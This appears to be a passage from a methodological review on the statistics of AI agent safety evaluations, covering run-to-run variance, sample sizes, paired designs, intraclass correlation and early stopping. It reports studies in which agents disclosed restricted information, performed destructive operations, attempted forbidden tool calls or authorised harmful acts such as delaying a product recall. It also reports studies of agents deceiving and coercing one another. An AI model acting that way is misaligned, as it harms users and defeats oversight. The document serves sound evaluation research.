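Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to set limits on time, processors and memory. The method is to run the tasks with far more resources than they need, then choose a limit that doesn't affect the scores. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. A simulated office that returns stored emails and documents avoids many of these problems, as long as it runs on adequate hardware.

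In some scenarios the agent also talks to a user, who is often played by a second language model. The simulated user's replies vary for the same reasons as the agent's, and they also depend on what the agent has just said. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) therefore treats the simulated user as part of the measuring apparatus. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the simulated user, and the results depended on which model played the user.

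Simulated users may also vary too little. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users were more uniform and more cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start and pushed back less when a conversation went wrong. Repeated runs with one simulated user therefore probably understate how much an agent's behaviour would vary with real customers. To test whether a mitigation still works when a customer is insistent, a team has to make sure that the simulated customer behaves that way.

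### Ten runs of the same tasks

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much agents' results vary in practice. It tested three models in two scaffolds at two temperatures, 0 and the one each developer recommends, giving 12 configurations. Each configuration attempted the 500 software repairs of SWE-bench Verified ten times, for a total of 60,000 trials, the same number as in the invented experiment. Automatic tests checked whether each repair worked.

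Most papers report a single run, and here the score depended noticeably on which run that was. The gap between the best and worst of ten runs was between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. For example, the model DeepSWE-preview solved between 28.8% and 32.4% of the tasks in one scaffold at its recommended temperature. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, which is a better guide than the gap because the gap tends to grow as researchers add runs. An improvement of 2 points between two single runs could easily be due to chance. (Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many runs would be enough, which is a subject for the next section.)

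Temperature 0 did not reduce the spread for any combination of model and scaffold, but it can change the average score. In the same scaffold, DeepSWE-preview's average fell from 31.4% at its recommended temperature to 20.4% at temperature 0, while Devstral-2 scored about the same at both. A team that tests an agent at temperature 0 and deploys it at temperature 1 may therefore have measured a rate that does not apply to the deployed agent.

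Two runs of the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory, the full record of what the agent wrote and what its tools returned. Setting the temperature to 0 only delayed the divergence. For DeepSWE-preview, the median position of the first difference was token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 at temperature 0.

In one task, the agent had to add a method to Paginator, a class in the web framework Django. Two runs of the model Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". In the first run, the agent searched a single file whose location it had assumed, put the new code in the wrong place, broke the syntax and failed. In the second, it searched a whole directory, studied the code more carefully and succeeded. Bjarnason and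 colleagues attribute the opposite outcomes to this difference in wording, but the runs could also have diverged at many later points, so the wording may not fully explain the outcomes.

A similar chance event could determine whether an office agent opens the email that contains a temptation. But the study measured coding success, so its figures don't show how much harm rates vary.

Stronger models are also inconsistent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks five times each. They set the temperature to 0 where they could, but reasoning models don't let users set it.

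They scored the consistency of each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if every run has the same outcome and 0 if exactly half succeed. With only five runs, the score tends to be somewhat too high, since a task with a 50% chance of success scores 0.2 on average rather than 0. Even so, consistency was low for all 15 models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Overall reliability, which also covers robustness and predictability, improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, so a team shouldn't assume that newer models need fewer repeats.

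A consistent agent isn't necessarily safe, since it could do harm every time, but consistency does make problems easier to fix. The same researchers point out in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that developers can target failures that always occur on the same tasks, but not failures that move from task to task.

### Repeated refusals

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) studied run-to-run variation in a safety test much simpler than an agent trial. He sent 876 harmful requests to four small models (7 to 12 billion parameters) at four temperatures, with five seeds at each, so every model answered every request 20 times. This produced 70,080 responses. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

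Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests received more than one label. Requests for copyrighted material were by far the least stable. Some of the variation came from borderline answers. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average share of requests with mixed labels fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. A little came from the judge, which gave mixed labels to 9 of the 154 requests that Qwen 2.5 answered identically five times at temperature 0.

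Larsen then asked how often a single response would mislead an evaluator. He took the most common of the 20 labels as the truth. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response gave the wrong label for about 7.5% of requests (he also gives the figure as 7.6%). That figure mixes all four temperatures. At a fixed temperature, with the most common of five labels as the truth, the agreement was:

| Responses per request | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
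|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% |
| Three | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% |

He recommends one response per request at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, more at higher temperatures, and ten if the evaluator mixes temperatures. These numbers are probably a little optimistic, because the responses he checked had also helped determine the true label.

This advice may not suit long agent trials. Larsen's models gave one answer of at most 512 tokens, and changes in wording rarely affected the label because a refusal can be phrased in many ways. At temperature 0, Llama's five responses differed in wording for 27% of requests but in label for only 5%, so one run was almost enough to classify a refusal. In a longer trial, a change in wording has more chances to change what the agent does. The agents in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment made about 31 tool calls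 per trial, and their scores varied at least as much at temperature 0 as at higher temperatures.

Larsen's test also aimed to find the most common label, whereas a mitigation comparison needs the rate of harm. If an agent does harm in 10% of trials of a scenario, its most common label is "safe", and a single trial gives that label 90% of the time. Three trials would all look safe 73% of the time. One or three trials may be enough to label the scenario, but they are far too few to show whether a mitigation has lowered the rate from 10% to 5%.

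### The chance of harm over several trials

A low rate of harm can still be a problem if people repeat a task often. Larsen looked at the 454 combinations of model and request in which at least one response complied fully. The median expected number of attempts to get full compliance was 2.

Researchers who test coding agents use two measures for repeated attempts. Pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^*k* is the probability that all *k* succeed. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability *p*, pass@*k* is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^*k* is *p*^*k*. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

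If an agent takes a harmful action in a fraction *p* of trials of one scenario, the probability that it stays safe in all *k* trials is (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the probability of at least one harmful action is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An agent that does harm in 1% of trials has a 10% chance of doing so at least once in 10 trials, and a 63% chance in 100.

This formula can give a badly wrong answer when it uses the average rate over all scenarios. The earlier model always does harm in 8 of the 20 scenarios and never in the rest. If a user picks one scenario at random and runs it five times, the chance of harm is 40%, because repeating a scenario never changes the outcome. Using the average rate of 40%, the formula gives a 92% chance of harm in five trials.

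Real agents show the same pattern less starkly. In the second scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on average at its recommended temperature. With that average, the formulas predict that five attempts would solve 88% of tasks at least once and 0.5% every time. Bjarnason and colleagues report 52.9% and 15.5%. Some tasks are easy for the agent and others are nearly impossible, so extra attempts help less than the average suggests.

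The average is the right number when each trial's scenario is drawn independently from the same mix. If five users each bring a random task from the 20, the chance that at least one suffers harm is 92%. A team therefore needs to know whether its agent will face the same situation repeatedly or different ones.

The distinction can also change which mitigation looks better. Suppose mitigation A again stops the harm in 4 of the 8 harmful scenarios, while mitigation B halves the rate in all 8, so both leave an average rate of 20%. If users run one random scenario five times, the chance of at least one harmful run is 20% with mitigation A and 39% with mitigation B. If they run five different random scenarios, the chance is 67% with either.

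Even using a separate rate for each scenario can cause errors when there are few trials. Suppose an agent does harm in 3 of 10 trials, and a researcher wants to know the chance of at least one harmful trial in 5. Using the observed 30% rate gives 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. A better method is to count the possible sets of 5 trials. Of the 252 ways to choose 5 of the 10 trials, 231 include at least one harmful trial, so the estimate is 231/252, or 92%. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) explains that the counting method is unbiased, unlike the shortcut, but needs at least *k* trials per task, where *k* is the size of the set (5 in this example).

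For a larger *k*, they fit a curve to the distribution of rates across tasks. When they extrapolated from 10 trials per task to 60, this reduced the average error in pass^60 from 11.95 to 4.89 percentage points. Their data came from maths and science questions, and the method assumes that repeated attempts are independent. The invented experiment repeats each scenario 100 times, so it could use the counting method for any *k* up to 100, but it would still average over only 20 scenarios. Tironi and colleagues' 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide with 30 tasks and five trials of each.

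## How many trials one comparison needs

The earlier experiment with 100 trials per condition was too small to reliably detect a fall from 40% to 30%. The number of trials needed depends mostly on the size of the effect, but also on whether the team compares the two conditions scenario by scenario.

### Two independent rates

Suppose a team runs *n* independent trials of one model in each of two conditions. The harmful-action rate is *p*₀ without the mitigation and *p*₁ with it. The standard error of the observed difference is √([*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)]/*n*).

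The result is significant if the observed difference is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The observed difference varies around the true one, and in 80% of experiments it falls short by no more than 0.84 standard errors. The experiment therefore has 80% power if the true difference equals 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Solving for *n* gives the number of trials per condition:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

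| Rate without mitigation | Rate with mitigation | Trials per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 79 |
| 40% | 30% | 354 |
| 40% | 35% | 1,468 |
| 40% | 39% | 37,510 |
| 10% | 5% | 432 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,316 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. If a mitigation halves the harm rate, the effect is easy to detect when the baseline is 40% and hard when it is 2%. Very rare harms also need different methods, which a later section covers. Raising power from 80% to 90% changes 0.84 to 1.28 in the formula and requires about a third more trials.

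With 100 trials per cell, a team has 80% power to detect a fall from 50% only if the fall is at least about 19 percentage points. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a safety testing exercise with 156 tasks for each combination of model and language. A difference of 2% was about three tasks, so the testers gave more weight to patterns of behaviour than to exact figures.

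Cartagena and Teixeira also tested whether software that blocks forbidden tool calls discourages agents from attempting them. No model's rate of attempts changed significantly, and the largest change was 4.5 percentage points. But with about 252 trials per group, the experiment had 80% power only for effects of at least 10 to 13 points. They rightly conclude only that they could not detect a deterrent effect.

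Those 252 trials were 84 set-ups run three times each, so they were not independent, and the true detectable effect was probably larger. To check their comparisons of system prompts, the researchers repeated them using one randomly chosen run of each set-up. Thirteen of the 16 significant differences remained significant, including the benefit of the safety paragraph for all six models.

### Pairing by scenario

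A team that runs the same scenarios in both conditions can pair the results by scenario. It subtracts one condition's rate from the other's for each scenario, then calculates the standard error from the spread of these differences. Pairing removes the variation that comes from some scenarios being more dangerous than others in both conditions.

*A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) compares versions of the model Mistral-Large in ten scenarios, such as delaying a product recall, with 240 responses per scenario. The version labelled "Helpful" authorised the harmful act in 78.2% of responses, and the one labelled "VA" did so in 63.3%. The rates varied widely between scenarios, from 55% to 96% for the Helpful version, but the VA version had a lower rate than the Helpful version in all ten.

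If an analyst ignores the pairing and compares the two sets of ten rates, the difference of 15 points has a standard error of 7.6 points, and its 95% interval includes zero. With pairing, the standard error is 2.5 points and the interval runs from 9 to 21. This interval extends 2.26 standard errors to either side instead of 1.96 because there are only ten scenarios. An unpaired analysis would have needed about nine times as many scenarios for the same precision.

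Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended paired analysis for language model tests and gave a formula for the number of questions, which much later work cites. He compared two models, but the formula also works for two conditions, with scenarios in place of questions:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/*K*_A + σ_B²/*K*_B) / δ²

Here *n* is the number of scenarios, δ is the smallest effect the team wants to detect, and ω² is the variance of the true effect across scenarios. For conditions A and B, σ_A² and σ_B² are the average run-to-run variances within a scenario, and *K*_A and *K*_B are the numbers of trials per scenario.

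In one of Miller's examples, ω² is 1/9, both run-to-run variances are 1/6, and there are 198 questions. Going from 1 to 10 answers per question lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Unlimited answers would lower it only to 6.6 points, because they don't reduce ω².

In another example there is no run-to-run variation, and detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions. Miller therefore suggests that new tests should contain at least 1,000. (He gets ω² = 1/9 from two models whose scores each have a variance of 1/12 and a correlation of 0.5. Those inputs actually give 1/12, so 727 questions would be enough.)

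### Why seeds can't pair trials

Pairing individual trials, for example by giving trial 37 the same random seed in both conditions, is unlikely to make the paired trials much more alike than any other two trials of that scenario. Once a safety prompt has changed the probabilities, the same random draws can produce different words, and from then on the two trials draw from different sets of possible continuations. Even without a change of prompt, Bjarnason and colleagues saw runs diverge almost immediately.

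*Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (2026) compares standard models with less restricted versions on 30 tasks, using five seeds per task. One of its tests pairs runs by task and seed and counts each pair as an observation. Another averages the differences within each task first, so each task counts as one observation. The second test is safer because the five pairs from one task are not independent.

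An exception is a mitigation that does nothing until the agent proposes a risky action. If a team can make both the model and the tools exactly repeatable, trials with and without the mitigation will be identical until the mitigation first intervenes, so pairing them makes sense.

### Checking whether a test is large enough

If each scenario has only one trial per condition, McNemar's test can be used to compare two conditions. Pairs in which both trials were harmful or both were safe don't show which condition is better, so the test uses only discordant pairs, in which one trial was harmful and the other safe. It measures whether significantly more of these pairs favour one condition than the other.

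*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) applies this reasoning to public leaderboards. For a test with *N* questions, the minimum detectable effect is 2.8σ_D/√*N*, where σ_D is the standard deviation of the paired differences. Detecting a gap δ takes *N*\* = (2.8σ_D/δ)² questions. If the resolution ratio, *N*/*N*\*, is below 1, the test has too few questions to detect a gap of δ with 80% power.

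On HellaSwag, a test with 10,042 questions, Gemma 7B beat Llama 3 8B by 0.46 percentage points. Gemma alone was right on 295 questions and Llama alone on 249, which gives a P value of 0.049. But detecting such a small gap reliably would take 20,255 questions, about twice as many as the test has, so the resolution ratio is about 0.5. Any result that only just reaches significance has roughly this ratio, because 1.96² is about half of 2.8². For a single comparison, the ratio contains no more information than the P value, as Kotawala acknowledges, but it makes the shortage of questions obvious.

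Of 40 comparisons on one leaderboard, 11 had a ratio below 1. These included all seven with gaps of 2 points or less, and none of the 23 with gaps above 5 points. Pairing reduced the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's formula is also paired.)

Similar questions can raise the requirement again. Separating two neighbouring models on another leaderboard appeared to take only 433 questions. When Kotawala allowed for the gap between the models varying by subject, such as law or physics, the number rose to 13,621, more than the 12,032 questions in the test.

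Kotawala also warns about a shortcut that wrongly halves the required sample. Suppose the two rates are 65% and 60%, and the correlation between paired outcomes is 0.3. An unpaired comparison needs about 1,470 trials per condition, and multiplying by 1 − 0.3 gives the correct number of pairs, about 1,030. But some people start from a formula that includes the random variation of only one condition. That formula gives 736 trials, so they plan for only 515 pairs. A team can check its calculator by entering 40% and 35%, which should give about 1,470 trials per condition, as in the table above. If the answer is close to 736, it needs doubling.

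### How many runs of a fixed set of tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many runs of their 500 coding tasks a comparison needs. If a score has a standard deviation of σ between runs, detecting a difference of Δ between two agents takes 2 × (2.8σ/Δ)² runs of each. They used the lowest, median and highest standard deviations from their own experiment:

| Difference to detect | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
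|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the median, detecting a difference of 2 points takes 9 runs of each agent, or 4,500 trials, and detecting 1 point takes 36 runs, or 18,000 trials. The entries of 1 assume that the team knows the standard deviation from earlier data, because it can't be estimated from a single run.

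This calculation treats the 500 tasks as fixed, but the other agent might do better on a different 500. If the true difference between the agents varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 33 points, as in Miller's example, even unlimited runs of these 500 tasks would detect only an average difference above about 4 points across tasks in general.

The gap is much wider in the invented experiment, which has only 20 scenarios. If the result in each scenario varies as much from run to run as the result on each coding task, the score for one run through all 20 has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √(500/20) = 7.5 points. With 100 runs per condition, the team could detect an effect as small as about 3 points on one model in these 20 scenarios. The smallest effect it could detect for similar scenarios in general could be about 26 points, if the effect varies as much between scenarios as in the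 earlier example, where mitigation A stopped all harm in 4 scenarios and changed nothing in 16.

A study therefore needs a separate power calculation for each kind of claim it plans to make. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which measures persuasion, deception and coercion between agents, had enough data to detect effects of 2 to 3 points overall and 10 points or less in single environments. For a single feature in a single cell, it could not reliably detect any effect below 40 points.

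### Six models on the same tasks

In *Workerville*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested how an agent's supervisor, colleagues and memories affect its behaviour. They wrote 210 workplace tasks and ran them under 16 conditions with six models. The conditions differed in whether the supervisor's messages, the other agents' messages and the agent's stored memories were protective, neutral or harmful. A protective supervisor, for example, reminds the agent to get approval, while a harmful one presses it to act first. Judge models decided whether the agent disclosed restricted information, carried out a destructive operation or did the job badly.

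The researchers paired trials of the same model on the same task, then pooled the pairs from all six models and applied McNemar's test. These are some of the contrasts:

| Change | Outcome | Pairs | Rates | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protective to harmful supervisor | Disclosure | 1,026 | 4.3% → 51.1% | +46.8 (43.5 to 50.0) |
| Protective to harmful colleagues | Destruction | 1,080 | 4.5% → 52.0% | +47.5 (44.3 to 50.7) |
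| Protective to harmful memories | Disclosure | 1,047 | 3.5% → 40.3% | +36.8 (33.6 to 39.9) |
| Protective colleagues added to harmful supervisor | Disclosure | 985 | 50.4% → 44.1% | −6.3 (−9.9 to −2.6) |
| Protective colleagues added to harmful supervisor | Destruction | 1,034 | 49.2% → 40.4% | −8.8 (−12.4 to −5.2) |
| Protective colleagues added to harmful supervisor | Poor work | 453 | 60.7% → 62.5% | +1.8 (−3.4 to +6.9) |

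All but the last were significant after correction for multiple tests. The protective colleagues are the closest thing here to a mitigation. Judging from the disclosure figures, about 200 pairs went from harmful to safe when these colleagues were present, and about 140 went from safe to harmful.

McNemar's test assumes that the 985 pairs are independent, which they probably aren't. Each task contributes up to six pairs, one per model, and if the colleagues' advice is especially relevant to a task, it may help several models at once. The interval would then understate the true uncertainty.

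Another analysis in the same study supports this suspicion. Luo and colleagues calculated some intervals by resampling whole tasks, which keeps all six models' results for a task together. This method gave an interval 9.5 points wide for the average effect on disclosure across four conditions with two or three harmful influences. The pooled pairs gave intervals only 7.1 to 7.5 points wide for each condition alone, although an average over four conditions should be more precise than any one of them.

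This hardly matters for effects of 40 points. But if the interval for protective colleagues and disclosure widens in the same proportion, it runs from a fall of about 11 points to a fall of only 1.5 points.

Resampling tasks also doesn't show how other models would respond, and the effect differed widely among the six tested. Adding protective colleagues lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's disclosure rate from 65.9% to 47.0%, but raised Qwen 3.5 Plus's from 31.3% to 45.6%. With the six models as the units, the interval runs from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 10. The experiment is good evidence that protective colleagues reduced disclosure on average for these models on tasks like these, but weak evidence that they would do so for another model.

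### Pilots

All these formulas require rates or variances that the team doesn't know yet. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises estimating the sample size from a pilot and adding a margin. Miller points out that the pilot needs several answers per question, because a single answer can't separate run-to-run variation from differences between questions. If the questions come in related groups, the pilot should include whole groups.

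The margin matters because small pilots are imprecise. If an agent does harm in 8 of 20 pilot trials, the observed rate is 40%, and 79 trials per condition would seem enough to detect a mitigation that halves it. But the true rate could be 20%, and detecting a halving would then take 197 trials per condition.

A pilot is a poor guide to the size of the mitigation effect. A team that sees a lucky fall of 30 points in the pilot and plans to detect 30 points will run too few trials. The team should instead plan to detect the smallest effect that would change its decision to use the mitigation. If it rewrites its scenarios after the pilot, it should leave the pilot trials out of the final analysis.

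For complicated designs, statistical power is easier to estimate by simulation than with a formula. Researchers generate artificial data with a known effect, analyse them as they would the real data, and repeat this many times. Power is the share of repetitions in which the effect is significant. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) used this method for an experiment on whether the layout of an instruction file affects how well coding agents follow it. With 50 runs per condition, the experiment had at least 98% power to detect a shift of 15 points. For a shift of 10 points, power ranged from 70% for the file's size to 99% for its position and for conflicting instructions.

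### Unequal groups

Miller's formula allows different numbers of trials in the two conditions, which can help when several mitigations share a control. In the invented experiment, each model has 6,000 trials, or 2,000 per condition. The best split for comparing both mitigations with the control gives the control √2 times as many trials as each mitigation, or about 2,485 for the control and 1,757 for each mitigation. Equal groups are simpler and nearly as good, because this split reduces the variance of those comparisons by only 3% and increases the variance of the comparison between the two mitigations by 14%.

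Cost can be a better reason to run unequal numbers of trials. If a trial with a verifier costs four times as much as a control trial, running half as many verifier trials as control trials gives the same precision as an equal split for 10% less money.

Reusing old control trials requires the fewest new trials, but it is risky if the model has changed since. Chettupalli and Dingari (2026), in *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps*, simulated tests of agent "skills", which are instruction files meant to improve an agent's work. In one scenario, the skill was useless, but the provider had improved the model after the control trials. Every statistical test they tried wrongly accepted the skill in 65% to 99% of simulations. Running the trials with and without the skill at the same time mattered more than the choice of test.

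### Stopping early

Stopping a comparison as soon as the difference is significant saves trials but makes false positives much more common, because each look at the data is another point at which a significant difference could appear by chance. If a team checks its results five times at even intervals, with a threshold of 0.05 each time, a mitigation that does nothing will appear to have an effect about 14% of the time.

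Checking results more often produces more false positives. In Chettupalli and Dingari's simulations, repeating an ordinary test after every pair of trials accepted useless skills 20.0% to 34.5% of the time, depending on the set-up. Checking a 95% confidence interval after every ten pairs accepted them 9.7% to 19.9% of the time. *AV-AIVAT* (2026), a paper on card-playing agents, reports a simulation with no true effect in which 61% of 2,000 experiments produced a false positive. Half of those false positives occurred within the first 59 hands.

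One solution is to plan a few looks at the data and use a stricter threshold at each. With five looks, requiring a P value below about 0.016 every time keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. Another is an anytime-valid test, which lets the team look as often as it likes.

Chettupalli and Dingari use an anytime-valid test based on betting. In a simple version, a team starts with an imaginary $1 and stakes half its money on the mitigation before each pair of trials. If the control trial is harmful and the mitigation trial is safe, the team's money grows by half. If the reverse happens, it loses half. If both trials have the same outcome, nothing changes. When the mitigation is useless, the bets are fair, so the team has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. If it reaches $20, which takes eight wins if there are no losses, it can stop and declare that the mitigation works.

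The researchers compared a more efficient version of this test with an ordinary test of fixed size. This is the average number of pairs each one used:

| True effect | Power | Fixed size | Betting, skill works | Betting, skill useless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 80% | 137 | 148 | 227 |
| 10 points | 95% | 239 | 167 | 313 |
| 16.6 points | 80% | 55 | 57 | 97 |
| 16.6 points | 95% | 96 | 64 | 147 |

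The betting test saves no pairs on average at 80% power. At 95% power, it saves about a third if the skill works, but uses more if the skill is useless. An older method, the sequential probability ratio test, needed fewer pairs than the betting test in all these cases, but it only suits outcomes that are either harmful or safe, and the team has to specify the expected effect in advance.

Kotawala's results look less favourable, mostly because his anytime-valid test had higher power than the fixed test he compared it with. It took 1.84 to 2.32 times as many questions, but it detected 97% to 100% of the differences, while the fixed test had 80% power. Raising the fixed test's power to 97% would take 1.88 times as many questions.

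Some teams stop running trials once the estimate is precise enough, regardless of which condition is ahead. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends this for exploratory work, with Bayesian intervals whose interpretation doesn't depend on when data collection ended. The method requires a random order of test items and a model that doesn't change during the test. This rule is fairly harmless, but stopping as soon as the interval excludes zero can still produce many false positives, particularly if the analysis doesn't assume beforehand that large effects are unlikely.

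*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) notes that early stopping also makes results harder to reproduce, because the stopping point varies from one repetition of the experiment to another. An experiment that stops after a run of lucky results also tends to exaggerate the effect. An ordinary confidence interval is not valid after early stopping, so the team should report a confidence sequence, a series of wider intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true value. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) develops such intervals for language model tests.

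The type of pair also determines what an early result means. Chettupalli and Dingari generate a new variant of the task for each pair, so their test can support a claim about similar tasks. In the invented experiment, a betting test on repeats of the same 20 scenarios could show only that the mitigation works on those 20, however quickly it reached $20. The team would also need to run each scenario equally often in both conditions throughout, so that stopping early didn't leave the most dangerous scenarios untested.

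## More repeats, more scenarios or more scaffolds

A team that can run 60,000 trials has to divide them among repeats, scenarios and scaffolds, and how it divides them can matter more than the total. The best split between repeats and scenarios depends mainly on how much the mitigation's effect varies between scenarios and how much the outcome varies between repeats of the same scenario.

### The variance of an average effect

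Take one model and one mitigation, tested in *S* scenarios with *R* repeats per condition. As in Miller's sample-size formula, let ω² be the variance of the true effect across scenarios and σ² the run-to-run variance, here the same in both conditions. A rate from *R* trials has a variance of σ²/*R*, so the difference between two such rates has a variance of 2σ²/*R*, and the estimated effect in one scenario varies around the overall average with a variance of ω² + 2σ²/*R*. Averaging over *S* independent scenarios divides this by *S*:

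variance of the average effect = ω²/*S* + 2σ²/(*SR*)

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes data noise, the variance from the choice of scenarios, from prediction noise, the variance between repeated runs of the same scenario. Adding scenarios reduces both, while adding repeats reduces only prediction noise.

In the invented experiment, *S* is 20 and *R* is 100. Suppose the effect has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points between scenarios, and the run-to-run variance is 0.15, as for an agent that does harm in about 18% of trials. The first term is 0.0625/20, or 0.003125, and the second is 0.3/2,000, or 0.00015. The standard error is the square root of their sum, about 5.7 percentage points. The choice of scenarios accounts for 95% of the variance.

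Running 200 scenarios with 10 repeats each keeps the number of trials the same but reduces the standard error to 2.2 points. The smallest effect the team could reliably detect falls from about 16 points to 6. If only the original 20 scenarios matter, the first term disappears and the standard error is 1.2 points.

The gain from extra scenarios is smaller if the mitigation works about equally well everywhere. In the earlier comparison of two versions of Mistral-Large, the standard error of 2.5 points from ten scenarios implies that the effect varied by only about 8 points between them. These are the standard errors for both cases, always with 2,000 trials per condition:

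| Scenarios | Repeats | Effect varies by 25 points | Effect varies by 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 5.7 | 2.2 |
| 40 | 50 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 20 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 200 | 10 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

A team that can't write more than 20 scenarios could still save money by running fewer repeats of each. If the effect has a standard deviation of 25 points across scenarios, cutting the repeats from 100 to 10 per scenario raises the standard error only from 5.7 to 6.8 points.

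### Intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences between scenarios rather than between repeats of the same scenario. If σ_b² is the variance of the true rates across scenarios, the ICC is σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ²). It is 0 if every scenario has the same rate, so a repeat is as informative as a new scenario. It is 1 if repeats of a scenario never differ, as with the model that always does harm in 8 scenarios and never in the other 12.

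*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* measured the ICC on two tests of task success. One was GAIA, a set of 165 general-assistant tasks at three levels of difficulty, and the other was a sample of 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires agents to combine facts from several documents. Most agents attempted every task 64 times. On FRAMES, the ICC ranged from 0.50 to 0.74 across eight agents. These are the results on GAIA for two models with web search, with the run-to-run variance that the published figures imply:

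| GAIA level | Model | Success rate | ICC | Run-to-run variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 0.08 |
| 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 0.05 |
| 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 0.06 |
| 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 0.06 |
| 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 0.04 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 0.09 |

At level 3, GPT-5's outcomes varied about twice as much from run to run as GPT-4o's, although the study interprets GPT-5's higher ICC as a sign that it was more consistent. GPT-4o had a low ICC because it failed almost every task almost every time, which left little variance between tasks. The ICC is useful for planning an experiment but can be misleading as a measure of an agent's consistency. Similarly, an agent that almost never does harm can have a low ICC for harm rates and still behave very predictably.

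The study also recommends a formula that greatly underestimates the standard error because it pools all trials as if they were independent. For GPT-4o at level 2, with 86 tasks and 5,504 trials, the formula gives √(0.232 × 0.768/5,504), or 0.6 percentage points. The study's own variance decomposition, σ_b²/*S* + σ²/(*SR*), gives 3.7 points. The printed confidence interval of 15.8% to 30.6% matches the decomposition. The recommended formula would have given 22.1% to 24.3%.

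The two answers differ because repeats of the same task tend to give similar results. Pooling understates the variance by a factor of about 1 + (*R* − 1) × ICC, the design effect. Here it is 1 + 63 × 0.662, or about 43, so the 5,504 trials give about as much information as 130 independent ones.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, showed that pooling can also make an interval too wide. They ran 16 models on 99 programming problems, five times with each of two prompts. The ICC was between 0.59 and 0.95. For the typical model, the pooled interval was about half the correct width for new problems. For these 99 it was twice the correct width, because the pooled formula counts differences in difficulty between problems as random variation between runs. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard were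 too close to separate.

### How many repeats it takes to measure the ICC

According to *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, estimates of the ICC settle after 8 to 16 trials per task at GAIA levels 1 and 2, and after about 32 at level 3. For GPT-4o at level 1, the estimate fell from 0.648 with 2 trials to 0.587 with 8 and 0.561 with 64.

Most of this fall is an artefact of the calculation. The study estimates the variance between tasks from the spread of their observed success rates, but those rates also differ by chance. This adds σ²/*R* to the estimate, which is large when there are few trials. Adding this term to the final estimates for GPT-5 at level 2 gives a predicted ICC of 0.773 with 2 trials, and the study reports 0.774.

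Zhou and colleagues removed the problem by subtracting σ²/*R*. They estimated the ICC from two or three runs on half of their problems and compared it with the value on the other half. The average error was 0.09 to 0.11, hardly worse than the 0.08 with all five runs. A team therefore doesn't need 32 repeats to plan its experiment.

The same correction applies to mitigation effects, where the amount to subtract is 2σ²/*R*. If the true effect varies by 25 points between scenarios, the spread measured in a pilot with 10 repeats per condition will typically be about 30 points. The pilot also needs enough scenarios, because with only 20, a measured standard deviation of 25 points is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 19 to 37.

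### When repeats are worth running

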